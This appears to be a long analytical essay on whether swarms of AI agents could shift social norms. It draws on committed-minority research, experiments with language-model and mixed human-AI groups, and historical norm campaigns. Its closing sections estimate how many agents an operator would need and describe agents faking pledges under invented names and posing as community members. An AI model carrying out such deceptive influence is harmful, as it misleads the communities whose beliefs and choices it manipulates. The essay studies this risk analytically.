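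The agents' position in the network also matters. As Macy and Evtushenko explain, when people respond to the share of others who have acted, each person who hasn't acted makes them less likely to join. Suppose two people will each act once 20% of the accounts they follow have done so. A newcomer who follows ten accounts needs to see two of them act, while a local celebrity who follows 1,000 needs to see 200. Two agents who befriend the newcomer can therefore get her to act, but would have little effect on the celebrity. If agents persuade several newcomers in the same circle, those people can then influence better-connected friends. Agents at the edge of a network may therefore have more influence than a celebrity, who reaches thousands of people but gives each of them only one example to follow.

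Centola could not test this prediction, because everyone within a network had the same number of buddies. Starting at the edge can also fail. If a single friendship links the newcomers to the rest of the town, people on the other side see only one adopter and don't adopt the behaviour themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues recommend roughly the opposite, persuading the best-informed community leaders first. Their advice fits choices where people want expertise, such as whether a new trainer is any good. Many norms depend more on people's fear of being different, which makes starting at the edge a better fit.

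### AI participants in human networks

Two recent experiments placed language models in networks of real people. For *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election and ran sessions of 10 to 28 participants. In each of three rounds, participants rated how strongly they believed a statement on a subject such as immigration or inflation, saw three responses and could revise their rating. They then chose three of six accounts to follow. In some sessions, all three responses came from other participants. In the rest, one came from a bot that used news articles to argue for the correct answer in a style tailored to the reader.

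On a five-point scale, people with a bot moved an average of 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for people without one. About 70% of those with a bot followed it at least once. They also followed more accurate people. Even after Proma and colleagues left out the most accurate account in each person's selection, the accounts they followed averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4, compared with 2.02 in sessions without bots. A bot can apparently change whom people listen to as well as what they believe, perhaps because people whose views have shifted look for others who agree with them.

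The bot had big advantages over an agent on a real platform. The researchers gave it the right answers and showed its message to every participant. They also told participants that a bot might be present, so nobody was fully deceived. Since the bot replaced an ordinary participant who might not know the answer, we can't tell how much of the effect came from AI and how much from better information. Proma and colleagues think a malicious bot could plausibly spread falsehoods in the same way, but they did not test one.

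In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) studied how statements change as they pass through a network. They filled a five-by-five grid with statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. At each of the 25 positions, a participant read the statements there and in neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. New participants took over each round, for eight rounds in all. One grid used 200 people, and another used 100 people and 100 turns by xAI's Grok model. Other grids used only Grok.

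Gaubert and colleagues measured polarisation as the variance of the statements, coded as −1 for against, 0 for neutral and 1 for in favour. Polarisation ended at 0.45 with people only, 0.36 on average with Grok only and 0.20 in the mixed grid, where statements against the claim disappeared. An agent that smooths over disagreement could therefore remove a minority view. But they ran the human and mixed grids only once each, with one question and one model, so the differences between them could be chance. The instructions also favoured consensus. When Grok was told to give its own opinion instead, polarisation in the Grok-only grids ended at 0.57. Each person took only one turn, so the experiment tracked changes in statements and cannot show that anybody changed their mind.

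### Whether people see the agents

Most of these results assume that people see the agents. Granovetter's crowd stands in one square, Centola emailed every invitation, and Proma and colleagues put the bot's message on the screen. On a large platform, a ranking algorithm determines which posts appear, and people read only a few of them. In the forum example, agents write 58% of the posts, so a resident who reads 20 at random will see about 12 from agents. If the site showed agents' posts a tenth as often as other posts, perhaps because the accounts were new, she would see two or three.

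*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed data from a music market with 14,000 users. It concluded that other people's choices affected which songs users tried, but not which ones they downloaded after listening, and that a song's position on the page influenced how the popularity signal worked. An operator who fakes popularity may therefore gain little more than attention. Attention could be enough to change a perceived norm, though, because people can judge a song by listening to it but have to infer what their neighbours accept from what they see.

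The objection is weaker where the agents can influence the ranking. Recommendation systems often treat popularity and engagement as signs of quality, as *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2018) explains, so early votes make an item more visible, which brings it more votes. Agents that vote for one another might push the alternatives off the page, which would remove one of the conditions for van de Rijt's self-correction. Ranking probably makes most swarms much less effective than their number of accounts suggests, and a few of them more effective.

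Nobody can yet reliably quantify this for a real town. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of mathematical models of opinion change, describes connecting such models more closely to data as an ongoing effort. The assumption that everyone sees everyone is most realistic in small groups. A chat of thirty neighbours usually has no ranking, and people would easily notice three new members who all like loose dogs, but somebody would probably ask which street they live on.

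## How large a committed minority must be to change a norm

Most people will change a habit if enough of those around them do, but an operator can instruct its AI agents never to change theirs. A subgroup that keeps to one alternative whatever the others do is called a committed minority, and the smallest one that can get the rest of the group to switch is called the critical mass. A well-known experiment puts the critical mass at about a quarter of the group, but other estimates range from 0.3% to 67%.

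### The naming game

Much of this research uses the naming game, a model of how a group comes to share a name for something when nobody is in charge. Suppose everyone in town calls one corner of the park the Hollow, except for a few committed players who call it Dog Corner. At each step, two players meet at random and one of them speaks:

1. The speaker says one of the names she knows, picked at random.
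2. If the listener doesn't know that name, he adds it to his list.
3. If he does know it, both players forget every other name.

Committed players ignore these rules and always say Dog Corner. A resident who hears "Dog Corner" for the first time then knows both names. She keeps whichever one she hears next and drops the other. When committed players are rare, the next speaker almost always says the Hollow, so she goes back to it. As committed players become more common, more residents hear Dog Corner twice in a row and start saying it to others.

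Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, report that earlier models, including one by Xie and colleagues from 2011, put the critical mass at about 10%. They also derive an exact figure for a simpler version in which only the listener updates. If p is the committed share, the old name can survive only while

p² − 14p + 1 ≥ 0

The left side falls to zero at p = 7 − 4√3, or about 7.2%. Above that, everyone ends up saying Dog Corner.

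When Mistry and colleagues let some players talk more than others and made the most talkative ones the committed minority, the threshold fell to about 0.1% of players in the equations and 0.2% in simulations. By their formula for how activity varies, the busiest 0.1% of players produce about 7% of all speech. The threshold is therefore still 7.2% when measured as the committed group's share of what people hear, however few members the group has.

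A committed minority must be larger when the network is divided into camps. On a map of links between 1,222 American political blogs, split into liberal and conservative camps, a randomly chosen committed group had to make up 15% of the blogs to change the norm. After the researchers reshuffled the links so that the camps disappeared, the group had to make up 5% if half the blogs already used the new name at the start, and about 9% if none did.

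### Ten groups of people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people recruited online and split into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players paired up at random, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player gained ten cents if the two names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know how many others were playing. Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates instructed by the researchers then began typing a different name and stuck to it until the end.

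In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and by the last round an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and 72% to 100% of the other players adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name took hold only in the group with the extra one. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in this experiment, where small groups played about 45 rounds on average, was between those two figures.

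This threshold is well above the 10% of the naming game, probably because people weighed more evidence than players in that model do. Centola and colleagues assume that each person remembers the last M names heard and says the most common one. In the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), they estimate M at about 12 from earlier experiments on the same website, which gives a threshold of 24.2% in large groups. The close match with the observed threshold is more impressive because the estimate of M came first. With that memory length, the model also correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices in the new experiment.

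Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, turned this model into a formula. Let C be the committed share and r the share of all spoken names that are the new one. Let Φ(r) be the chance that the new name holds a majority in an ordinary person's memory. The process can come to rest only where

r = C + (1 − C) × Φ(r)

In the model, committed players always say the new name, and the others say it if it is the name they have mostly heard. When the committed share is small, use of the new name among the others levels off at a low rate. If players remember their last 12 interactions and 21% of players are committed, it levels off at about 2% of the others. With 25% committed, it keeps rising until everyone uses the new name.

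| Names each person remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any share above zero, given time |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 40% |
| No limit | Approaches 50% |

The 11% follows from the formula, since Φ(r) is 3r² − 2r³ for a memory of three and the low solution disappears at C = 1/9. Experience therefore makes a convention harder to change. Newcomers who have heard a name three times are much easier to win over than people who have heard it every day for years, so a forum with a high turnover of members should be easier to tip than a settled one.

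### Groups made up only of AI agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with no people in it. In the main experiments, each group had 24 copies of one language model, which met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. The prompt set a reward of 100 points for a match and a penalty of 50 for a mismatch. It also listed the agent's last five encounters, but did not mention a wider group. Every group still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

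Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, they always settled on A, which single agents already preferred. But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have at the start. Given a choice between Q and M with no history, single agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, but all 40 groups settled on M.

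The bias came from how the model reacted to mixed experience. After one successful match, an agent almost always repeated the letter, and after one failure it almost always switched. Both reactions were about equally strong for Q and M. The difference appeared after two failures in a row:

- An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time.
- An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q next only 45% of the time.

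By the third encounter, agents were choosing M 56% of the time overall. More of them then met partners who played M, succeeded with it and kept playing it, so a slight preference became a norm for the whole group. Testing single agents on their first move would not have shown this.

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass by starting with groups whose members all agreed on one letter, then adding agents that always played the other.

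| Model | Groups (of 40) that chose M unprompted | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

A committed minority can convert agents to M more easily than to Q if their model already leans towards M. Each clash with a committed agent adds a failure to an ordinary agent's memory, and an agent with this lean needs few failures before it tries M and stays with it. A minority that promotes Q must overcome the lean in every encounter, because agents that try Q tend to drift back to M. In Llama 3.1 the lean was so strong that groups in full agreement on Q abandoned it even without committed agents.

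The bias explains the difference between the two columns better than it explains how large the minorities had to be overall. Llama 2 needed a large minority in either direction, and the minority sizes for M differed greatly between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 even though both always chose M. The well-known 2% figure is the least comparable in the table because it represents one agent among 48 and comes from three runs instead of ten, with a memory of three encounters instead of five and a different time limit.

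Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents invented anything. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success was to repeat it. The agents might therefore be repeating social science from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models Barrie and Törnberg questioned took it for a two-player game. If every pair had kept the letter from its first success, the group would have remained split among many letters. Knowing from textbooks to keep a successful convention also doesn't explain why a minority could overturn one.

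The reply is persuasive on the critical-mass results, but less so on whether agreement arose "spontaneously", since a model that tends to repeat what worked already has much of what it needs to reach agreement. The origin of the behaviour hardly matters to someone who wants to steer a community of agents. The age of the models matters more in practice. All four date from 2023 or 2024, and the threshold varied so much between them that we can't assume a figure for current models.

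### People and agents in the same group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents in the same groups. The people, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that any partner might be an AI. The agents ran on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Over 40 rounds, group members worked in random pairs. Both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure, made of geometric pieces, and they earned more when their sentences were more alike. The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of everyone's final sentences.

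| Agents in the group | People | Agents | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, and larger numbers made agreement harder. When agents were a large majority, agreement returned, but on the kind of description the agents used. The final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with 12.5% agents, and words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with 75%. People reported less agreement with the result at 75%.

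Each session had 24 participants, and the people and agents in each row add up to 24, so there was only one group per condition. The paper reports highly significant differences, but its tests rely on variation among members of the same group. Those members spend 40 rounds copying one another, so their final sentences are closer to one observation than to 24. The results therefore don't show whether a second group with three agents would also have agreed more than a second group with none. The 8% gain at the low end could easily be due to chance differences in who was in each group.

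There is somewhat more evidence for the drop at 33%. Chen and colleagues ran two more groups with eight agents, telling the agents in one to imitate their partners and in the other to stick to their own wording. Consensus in the first group did not differ significantly from the original 33% group, and in the second it was 9.6% lower than in the original. But another group, with eight agents on a smaller Qwen model, scored 0.73. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models have less influence, though the difference may just be variation between groups. The change in vocabulary at 75% is the least surprising result, because 18 of the 24 participants began with similar descriptions.

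The eight agents told to stick to their wording are the closest example in these studies of a committed AI minority among people. They made up a third of the group, a larger share than Centola and colleagues needed, but still did not get everyone to adopt their wording. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because a sentence can vary in many more ways than a name, the agents could still make small adjustments, and there was no established convention for them to overturn. None of these studies had AI agents hold firm against a convention that people had already settled on.

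### How many agents an operator would need

If the 25% threshold holds for people facing AI agents, m agents joining N people would reach it when m/(N + m) = 1/4, or m = N/3. Changing a norm in a forum of 200 people would then take 67 agents, so the 70 in the dog campaign would be just enough. In a population of a million, it would take more than 333,000.

Fewer agents could be enough if they post more often than people do. If each agent posts k times as often as a person and people read posts at random, the agents' share of what people read is km/(N + km), and the number of agents needed falls to N/(3k). If each agent posted ten times as often as a person, seven agents would be enough in the forum.

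| Threshold | 200 people, equal posting | 200 people, tenfold posting | A million people, equal posting | A million people, tenfold posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 3 | 111,112 | 11,112 |
| 25% | 67 | 7 | 333,334 | 33,334 |
| 40% | 134 | 14 | 666,667 | 66,667 |

The columns for tenfold posting assume that people encounter an account more often if it posts more, as happens when Mistry and colleagues let some players talk more than others. That assumption fails if readers count people instead of posts, if the site limits how often any one account appears, or if people mostly talk in pairs. In Centola's experiment, each confederate had about one encounter per round, like everyone else, so typing faster would not have increased their influence.

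Agents also can't be present in the park. If residents get half their evidence about the norm from what they see there, agents would have to supply half of what people read online to reach a quarter of the total. That would take 200 agents if each posts as often as a resident, or 20 if each posts ten times as often. If three-quarters or more of the evidence comes from the park, no number of agents will reach the threshold.

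The figures for a million people are misleading in the other direction, because nobody interacts with a million others. If the population were split into 5,000 separate forums of 200 people, an operator with 6,700 agents could work on a hundred forums at a time, moving on from each once it had adopted the new convention. A convention can last after its promoters leave, because by then everyone gains from keeping it. But in practice the forums would overlap, and members who met outsiders would keep hearing the old name.

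Simulations in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) suggest that a committed minority can be much smaller if its members move around the network. Each ordinary member copied the majority of its neighbours. Committed members needed to be roughly 25% of the population if they stayed put, but about a tenth of that if they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour. Much of this reduction depends on having enough time, because in most versions with movement the new convention eventually won whatever the starting share, but a real operator has to succeed before the site removes the accounts or people lose interest.

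### Norms that people have reasons to keep

Participants in these experiments didn't care whether a face was called Mary. They all gained by choosing the same name, nobody defended the old one, and they lost nothing by switching once others had switched. Shymanski and colleagues list what such models leave out, including values, punishment, legitimacy and differences in authority. A resident may keep her dog on a lead because a loose dog once bit her son, because she thinks of herself as a considerate owner, or because the town can fine her. She would still have these reasons after hearing a different view from a quarter of the forum.

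Centola's model can represent a simple kind of interest by making one option worth more than the other. The researchers found that a minority of less than 10% can establish a new norm if people value it twice as highly as the old one. They also found that a minority can still win when people prefer the old norm two to one, but they don't say how large it must be. Putting that preference into Wyse and Foxall's formula, with a memory of 12, raises the threshold from 24% to about 43%. Centola and colleagues say that overcoming a bias toward the old norm takes only a marginally larger minority, which can be true only if the bias is mild.

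An operator therefore has the best chance with a norm that people already want to drop, or that few of them have thought about. This resembles the result with the letters, where a minority far too small for Q could be more than enough for M. An operator also has a good chance where there is pluralistic ignorance, since most people would gladly abandon the norm if they thought others would too. Norms based on identity or law fit this pattern less well. A person who keeps a norm as part of her identity may take pride in being outnumbered. A legal rule depends on the people who write and enforce it, so it can outlast public support or change without the public's involvement.

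Estimates from outside the laboratory vary widely. Centola and colleagues cite studies of women in corporate leadership that suggested a critical mass of 30%, and later speculation that it might be close to 40%. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite other studies in which minorities of 0.3% set off large linguistic or social changes. These numbers don't measure the same thing. The women in a boardroom are not all committed to one alternative, and an organised 0.3% may have newspapers, money or many silent supporters behind it. No one assigned the size of these minorities at random, and people are more likely to study a small group that succeeded than the many that didn't.

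If agents were added to a population of a million people, about 3,000 would make up 0.3% of the new total and about 667,000 would make up 40%. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that some number of agents is enough to change a norm without knowing which norm it is, how much people hear about it from other sources and how many of them want it gone.

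## Open campaigns that changed norms quickly

Groups in a laboratory can replace a convention within a few dozen rounds, but the participants have little at stake. Evidence on weightier norms, such as those about marriage or driving, comes mostly from history, especially from campaigns whose organisers worked in the open. Each case raises the questions of how fast the norm changed, whether anyone coordinated the change, and what shows that the campaign caused it. The last is the hardest to answer, because campaigners tend to find support when a norm is already weakening for other reasons.

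Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right easily passes all three tests. It happened at five o'clock on a Sunday morning in September 1967. The government set the date, and nothing else could explain why millions of drivers changed sides at once. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) contrasts this with Pakistan, where a religious party told the pious to drive on the right while everyone else kept to the left. The party withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents. Swedish drivers had common knowledge of the new rule, meaning that they all knew it, knew that the others knew it, and so on. Without common knowledge, even a driver who thinks the right-hand side is better should stay on the left.

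### Foot-binding in China

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. When a girl was about six, her mother bent the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly, day and night, to produce a pointed foot about four inches long. The pain lasted for years, and by one estimate a tenth of the girls died. The Manchu rulers' ban in 1665 failed completely, but by 1950 the practice had almost disappeared.

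Mackie explains both the persistence and the collapse of foot-binding by treating it as a convention of the marriage market. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. A family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's prospects, even if every other family also wanted to stop. In his view, the solution was a public pledge. Missionaries founded the first anti-foot-binding society in 1874 and borrowed the idea from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so that the daughters would have somebody to marry.

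The argument is based on a diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling. To illustrate, in a made-up marriage market of 100 families, once x families have given up foot-binding, natural feet are worth x − 20 to a family and bound feet are worth x/2. Bound feet gain value as they become rarer because they make a daughter stand out more. If reformers then teach people about the harm, this teaching lowers the value of bound feet by 6 and raises the value of natural feet by 6.

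| Families that have stopped | Bound feet | Natural feet | Bound feet, after education | Natural feet, after education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −6 | −14 |
| 16 | 8 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 26 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 44 | 86 |

Before the education campaign, a family that stops binding alone sees its payoff drop from 0 to −20. If 20 families stop together, they are no worse off than when everyone was binding, so this is the smallest group worth organising. Other families have no reason to join until 40 have stopped. Education lowers this tipping point to 16. Since 20 families have already pledged to stop, every other family now does better by stopping too.

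In Mackie's diagram, members are tempted to break the pledge until the group reaches the tipping point, although he writes that the temptation ends once the group reaches its minimum size. With 20 families and no education campaign, a member who quietly goes back to binding gains 10. Publicity therefore matters even more than he suggests. Until the tipping point, members must keep the pledge against their own interest, and they do so because breaking it would disgrace the family.

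Foot-binding passes the first two tests. Reformers set up national societies in 1895 and 1897, one of which eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie's figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, show 99% of women with bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. These only make sense as shares of the girls born around those years, since many women with bound feet in 1899 were still alive in 1919. On that reading, the change came later than the dates suggest, because girls born in 1899 reached the usual age for binding around 1906. Nearly all of them still had their feet bound, a decade after the national campaign began.

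The change was even faster in Taiwan, where the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. That is too fast to be explained only by younger women replacing older ones, so many grown women must have unbound their feet. Taiwan's Japanese rulers had campaigned against the practice since 1895 and sponsored movements led by local elites, so this case combined persuasion with the power of a colonial state.

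The evidence on the third test is much weaker. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates (2017) argue that foot-binding in villages ended because of factories. Girls with bound feet sat at home and spun yarn or wove cloth, often for money. When cheap factory goods made this work worthless, families had less reason to keep girls sitting still. Bossen and Gates draw on interviews and surveys with thousands of elderly village women. They extend the argument to Ding County (Tinghsien), which is also famous for early experiments in mass education. Lin Jiao, in a review of the book, calls this perhaps the most surprising case, because Bossen and Gates attribute the decline there to industry and not to education.

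In *Economic correlates of footbinding*, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) analysed much of the same evidence and found that women who had heard of a ban when they were girls were just as likely to have had their feet bound as those who had not. Fines often led women to unbind their feet, then bind them again when the inspectors had gone. This is stronger evidence that the bans failed than that the pledges did, and what a woman remembers hearing as a girl is only an indirect guide to what her parents knew. But Mackie himself reports that the village women Gates surveyed almost never recalled any campaign message. He replies that the societies may have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of city elites.

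The link between footbinding and handwork is also less certain than it first appears. Bossen and Gates found that the odds of having bound feet were 2.144 times as high for girls who did handwork for income. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, who controlled for more factors, found that such girls were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet. In *How moral progress happens* (2022), Rose Hadshar reads the second result as a smaller effect, but the first figure compares odds and the second compares probabilities. If 60% of girls without paid handwork had bound feet, multiplying their odds by 2.144 would give 76%, which is only 1.27 times as likely. The two results may therefore be close. In Sichuan, however, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found a ratio of just 1.05. In their data from other provinces, the link narrowly lost statistical significance in a robustness check, and they attribute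 this to differences between regions.

Jiao notes that Bossen and Gates left marriage out of their statistical analysis, so they could not compare the two motives. Many families may have had both. Bossen and Gates quote a woman from Shaanxi province whose mother bound her feet when she was seven, in about 1935. Her mother warned her that her feet were too big and no one would want her, then took her home and sat her down to spin. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) considers both competition in marriage and the farm work a family lost when it bound a girl's feet. Rice needed more labour from women and children than wheat did. Where the land's suitability for rice relative to wheat was one standard deviation higher, the share of women with bound feet was 5.7 percentage points lower.

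Hadshar concludes that the campaign probably ended foot-binding years or even decades earlier in cities, but that villages would have stopped at about the same time without it. This seems fair, though the claim about cities rests on little data. Nobody surveyed the coastal cities at the time, and mills arrived there in the same years as the reformers, so their effects are hard to separate. The campaign's 300,000 members were less than 0.1% of a population of about 450 million. That is far below a threshold of a quarter, although a few dozen families in one town's marriage market could have been enough to change the norm there.

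In 1996 Mackie also suggested that pledges might end female genital cutting in parts of Africa, where he saw a similar trap. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% of the women and half of the men planned it for their own daughters. By 1998 villagers in Senegal had invented the same kind of pledge without having heard of his article. Mackie reports that it succeeded in the village of Malicounda and that nearby villages then made their own pledges. A correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation after the event, but it does not show what would have happened in those villages without a pledge.

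### The designated driver

In 1988 the Harvard School of Public Health tried to popularise in the United States the Scandinavian idea of a designated driver, who stays sober and drives friends home after a night of drinking. The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program* quoted a research director who hoped for "a fundamental shift in social norms". Harvard's staff spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood and met 250 influential people one by one. Over four years, writers put drink-driving messages, often about designated drivers, into more than 160 prime-time programmes, including *Cheers* and *Dallas*. The three main networks also ran advertisements, and the industry valued the donated airtime at over $100 million a year.

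The custom of having a designated driver spread quickly. In a 1991 poll, 37% of Americans said they had been one. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project* describes surveys in which researchers stopped drivers on weekend nights and tested their breath. Between 1986 and 1996, the share who called themselves designated drivers rose from 5% to 24.7%, and the share with any alcohol in their blood fell from 25.9% to 16.9%. About a third of the designated drivers in the 1996 survey had drunk some alcohol, though most of these were under the legal limit.

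Alcohol-related traffic deaths fell by 25% between 1988 and 1992, from 23,641 to 17,699, while other traffic deaths fell by 5%. If alcohol-related deaths had also fallen by 5%, there would have been about 4,800 more of them in 1992. This is a rough estimate of the combined effect of all efforts against drink-driving, and the designated driver campaign was only one of them. States had raised the minimum drinking age, mostly between 1984 and 1987, and new laws, stricter policing and the pressure group Mothers Against Drunk Driving also contributed. Deaths had already fallen rapidly in the early 1980s, before the campaign began.

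The school that ran the campaign published these figures, along with extracts from a case study that one of its professors co-wrote. According to the case study, a national campaign leaves no comparison group, which "precludes any definitive judgment" about its effect on deaths. The evidence that the campaign spread the custom is better than the evidence that it reduced deaths, since drinking-age laws don't explain why so many people started to call themselves designated drivers. Even so, the custom required little change from people, who could keep drinking on most nights out. Hardly anyone had a commercial reason to object, and most people already disapproved of drunk driving.

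Viewers knew that the characters in *Cheers* were fictional, and the show's writers had agreed to promote a norm through them. Invented people can apparently make a custom seem normal without deceiving anyone about who is speaking. But these characters appeared in programmes that millions of people already watched, and each viewer could assume that friends had seen the same episode.

### Radio in Rwanda

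Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which lasted about a hundred days, the radio station RTLM openly called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the broadcasts with villages that could not. Reception depended largely on the hills between a village and the transmitters. He measured participation by how many people the courts later prosecuted, and he attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station.

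The hills were there long before the genocide, so this is much stronger evidence of causation than the timing of a campaign. The broadcasts also increased violence in neighbouring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that, for violence by organised militias, this indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on villages with reception. Most of the station's influence on militia violence therefore seems to have spread from person to person.

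Radio might have persuaded listeners to hate, or it might have helped people who were already willing to kill to act together. In a 2012 version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott presents a model in which mass media increases participation by making coordination easier, in addition to any effect of the message itself. A person who hears a call to violence on a popular station also learns that neighbours have heard it. If taking part is safer when many others do, that knowledge can make someone more willing to join in even if their opinions have not changed.

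The political scientist Scott Straus argued that such messages matter "only when situated in a broader context of violence". Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that a comparison between villages cannot disprove this. All the villages, with or without radio reception, were in a country where soldiers, militias and officials were organising massacres. The study estimates what radio added under those conditions, so it provides little evidence of what the same broadcasts would do in a country at peace. Even on this estimate, about 90% of the violence had other causes.

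In a field experiment published in 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck used Rwandan radio for the opposite purpose. She randomly assigned about a dozen communities to listen to a drama about reconciliation or to one about health. After a year, listeners to the reconciliation drama had hardly changed their personal beliefs, but they had changed their view of what people in their community did and should do, for example about marrying outside one's group or speaking up in a disagreement. They also disagreed more openly and cooperated more when deciding how to share a cassette player.

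This fits the distinction between attitudes and perceived norms, and it is the clearest evidence in this section that a media programme can change one without the other. The change took a year, though, and participants listened in groups, where they could see their neighbours laugh or nod. Some of the effect may have come from hearing the drama together, since a person listening alone would have learned less about what others thought of it.

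### A court ruling and a failed campaign

One announcement from a trusted institution can sometimes change perceived norms, as a year of drama can. In Tankard and Paluck's surveys, the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling shifted perceived norms but did not reliably change attitudes. The ruling was weak evidence of what most Americans thought, since nine judges are not a sample of the public. But people may have assumed that such a court would not move far from public opinion, or that others would now go along with the ruling. The ruling also became common knowledge almost immediately.

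Perceived norms changed quickly, but the ruling was not a persuasion campaign, though activists had worked towards it for decades. The surveys before and after the ruling had no comparison group that missed the news. Tankard and Paluck's experiment before the ruling partly makes up for this, but it shifted attitudes as well as perceived norms. The two results are therefore better evidence that the ruling changed perceived norms than that it left attitudes unchanged.

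A campaign can be well funded and widely seen and still fail to change norms. From 1998 to 2004, Congress provided nearly $1 billion for a national campaign to keep young people off drugs, mainly marijuana. Most young people remembered seeing its advertisements regularly. Robert Hornik and colleagues evaluated the campaign in 2008 using repeated surveys of the same young people and found no sign that it reduced marijuana use. In some comparisons, those who had seen more advertisements later had weaker anti-drug norms and were more likely to start using marijuana.

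One possible reason is that each warning also implied that many teenagers used drugs. Frequent anti-drug advertisements may have worked like the litter on the hospital garage floor. The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit, because it appeared in only some analyses and exposure to the advertisements was not random. Still, a swarm of agents that complained every day about loose dogs could persuade a forum's members that everyone lets their dogs loose.

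The campaign also gave teenagers no way to find out which of their friends would join them in refusing marijuana. Its television advertisements encouraged them to say no, but the friends who offered them the drug had made no promise to refuse it. By contrast, a pledge in a Chinese town identified which families with marriageable sons had joined, and a designated driver's friends in the car benefited from the arrangement.

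### What AI agents could supply, fake or amplify

It is hard for agents to make public commitments of their own, because they have no sons to marry off and no family honour to lose. They can fake commitments by signing pledges under invented names. Suppose that ten real families in the marriage market pledge and agents add 30 false ones. Families who believe the total of 40 will think the market has reached its tipping point, even without an education campaign. If enough of them stop binding their daughters' feet before anybody checks, the real total will reach 40. If they discover the deception first, the ten families will have daughters with natural feet and only ten families to marry them into, which leaves them worse off than if they had never pledged. Fake commitments are therefore most useful for norms where people act before they meet the others who pledged, or never meet them.

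Agents could also organise real commitments without deceiving anyone. An agent could ask each family whether it would stop a practice if 19 others did, keep the answers private, and publish the names once 20 families had agreed. Harvard's staff needed 25 weeks to talk to 250 people in Hollywood, while agents could hold that many conversations in an afternoon. Organising commitments might be the most powerful use of agents in campaigns of this kind, for good or bad ends. It would still depend on people meaning what they promise and trusting whoever keeps the list.

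Agents can help make an announcement common knowledge by repeating it until everyone has seen it. In a forum where all members read the same threads, they can also fake some common knowledge by posing as members who have already heard and accepted the news. But private messages tailored to each reader create no common knowledge, just as private letters could not have replaced the forum's public ballot. An operator therefore can't use the same message to suit each reader and to show readers what they all know, but a swarm could combine one public thread with many private conversations.

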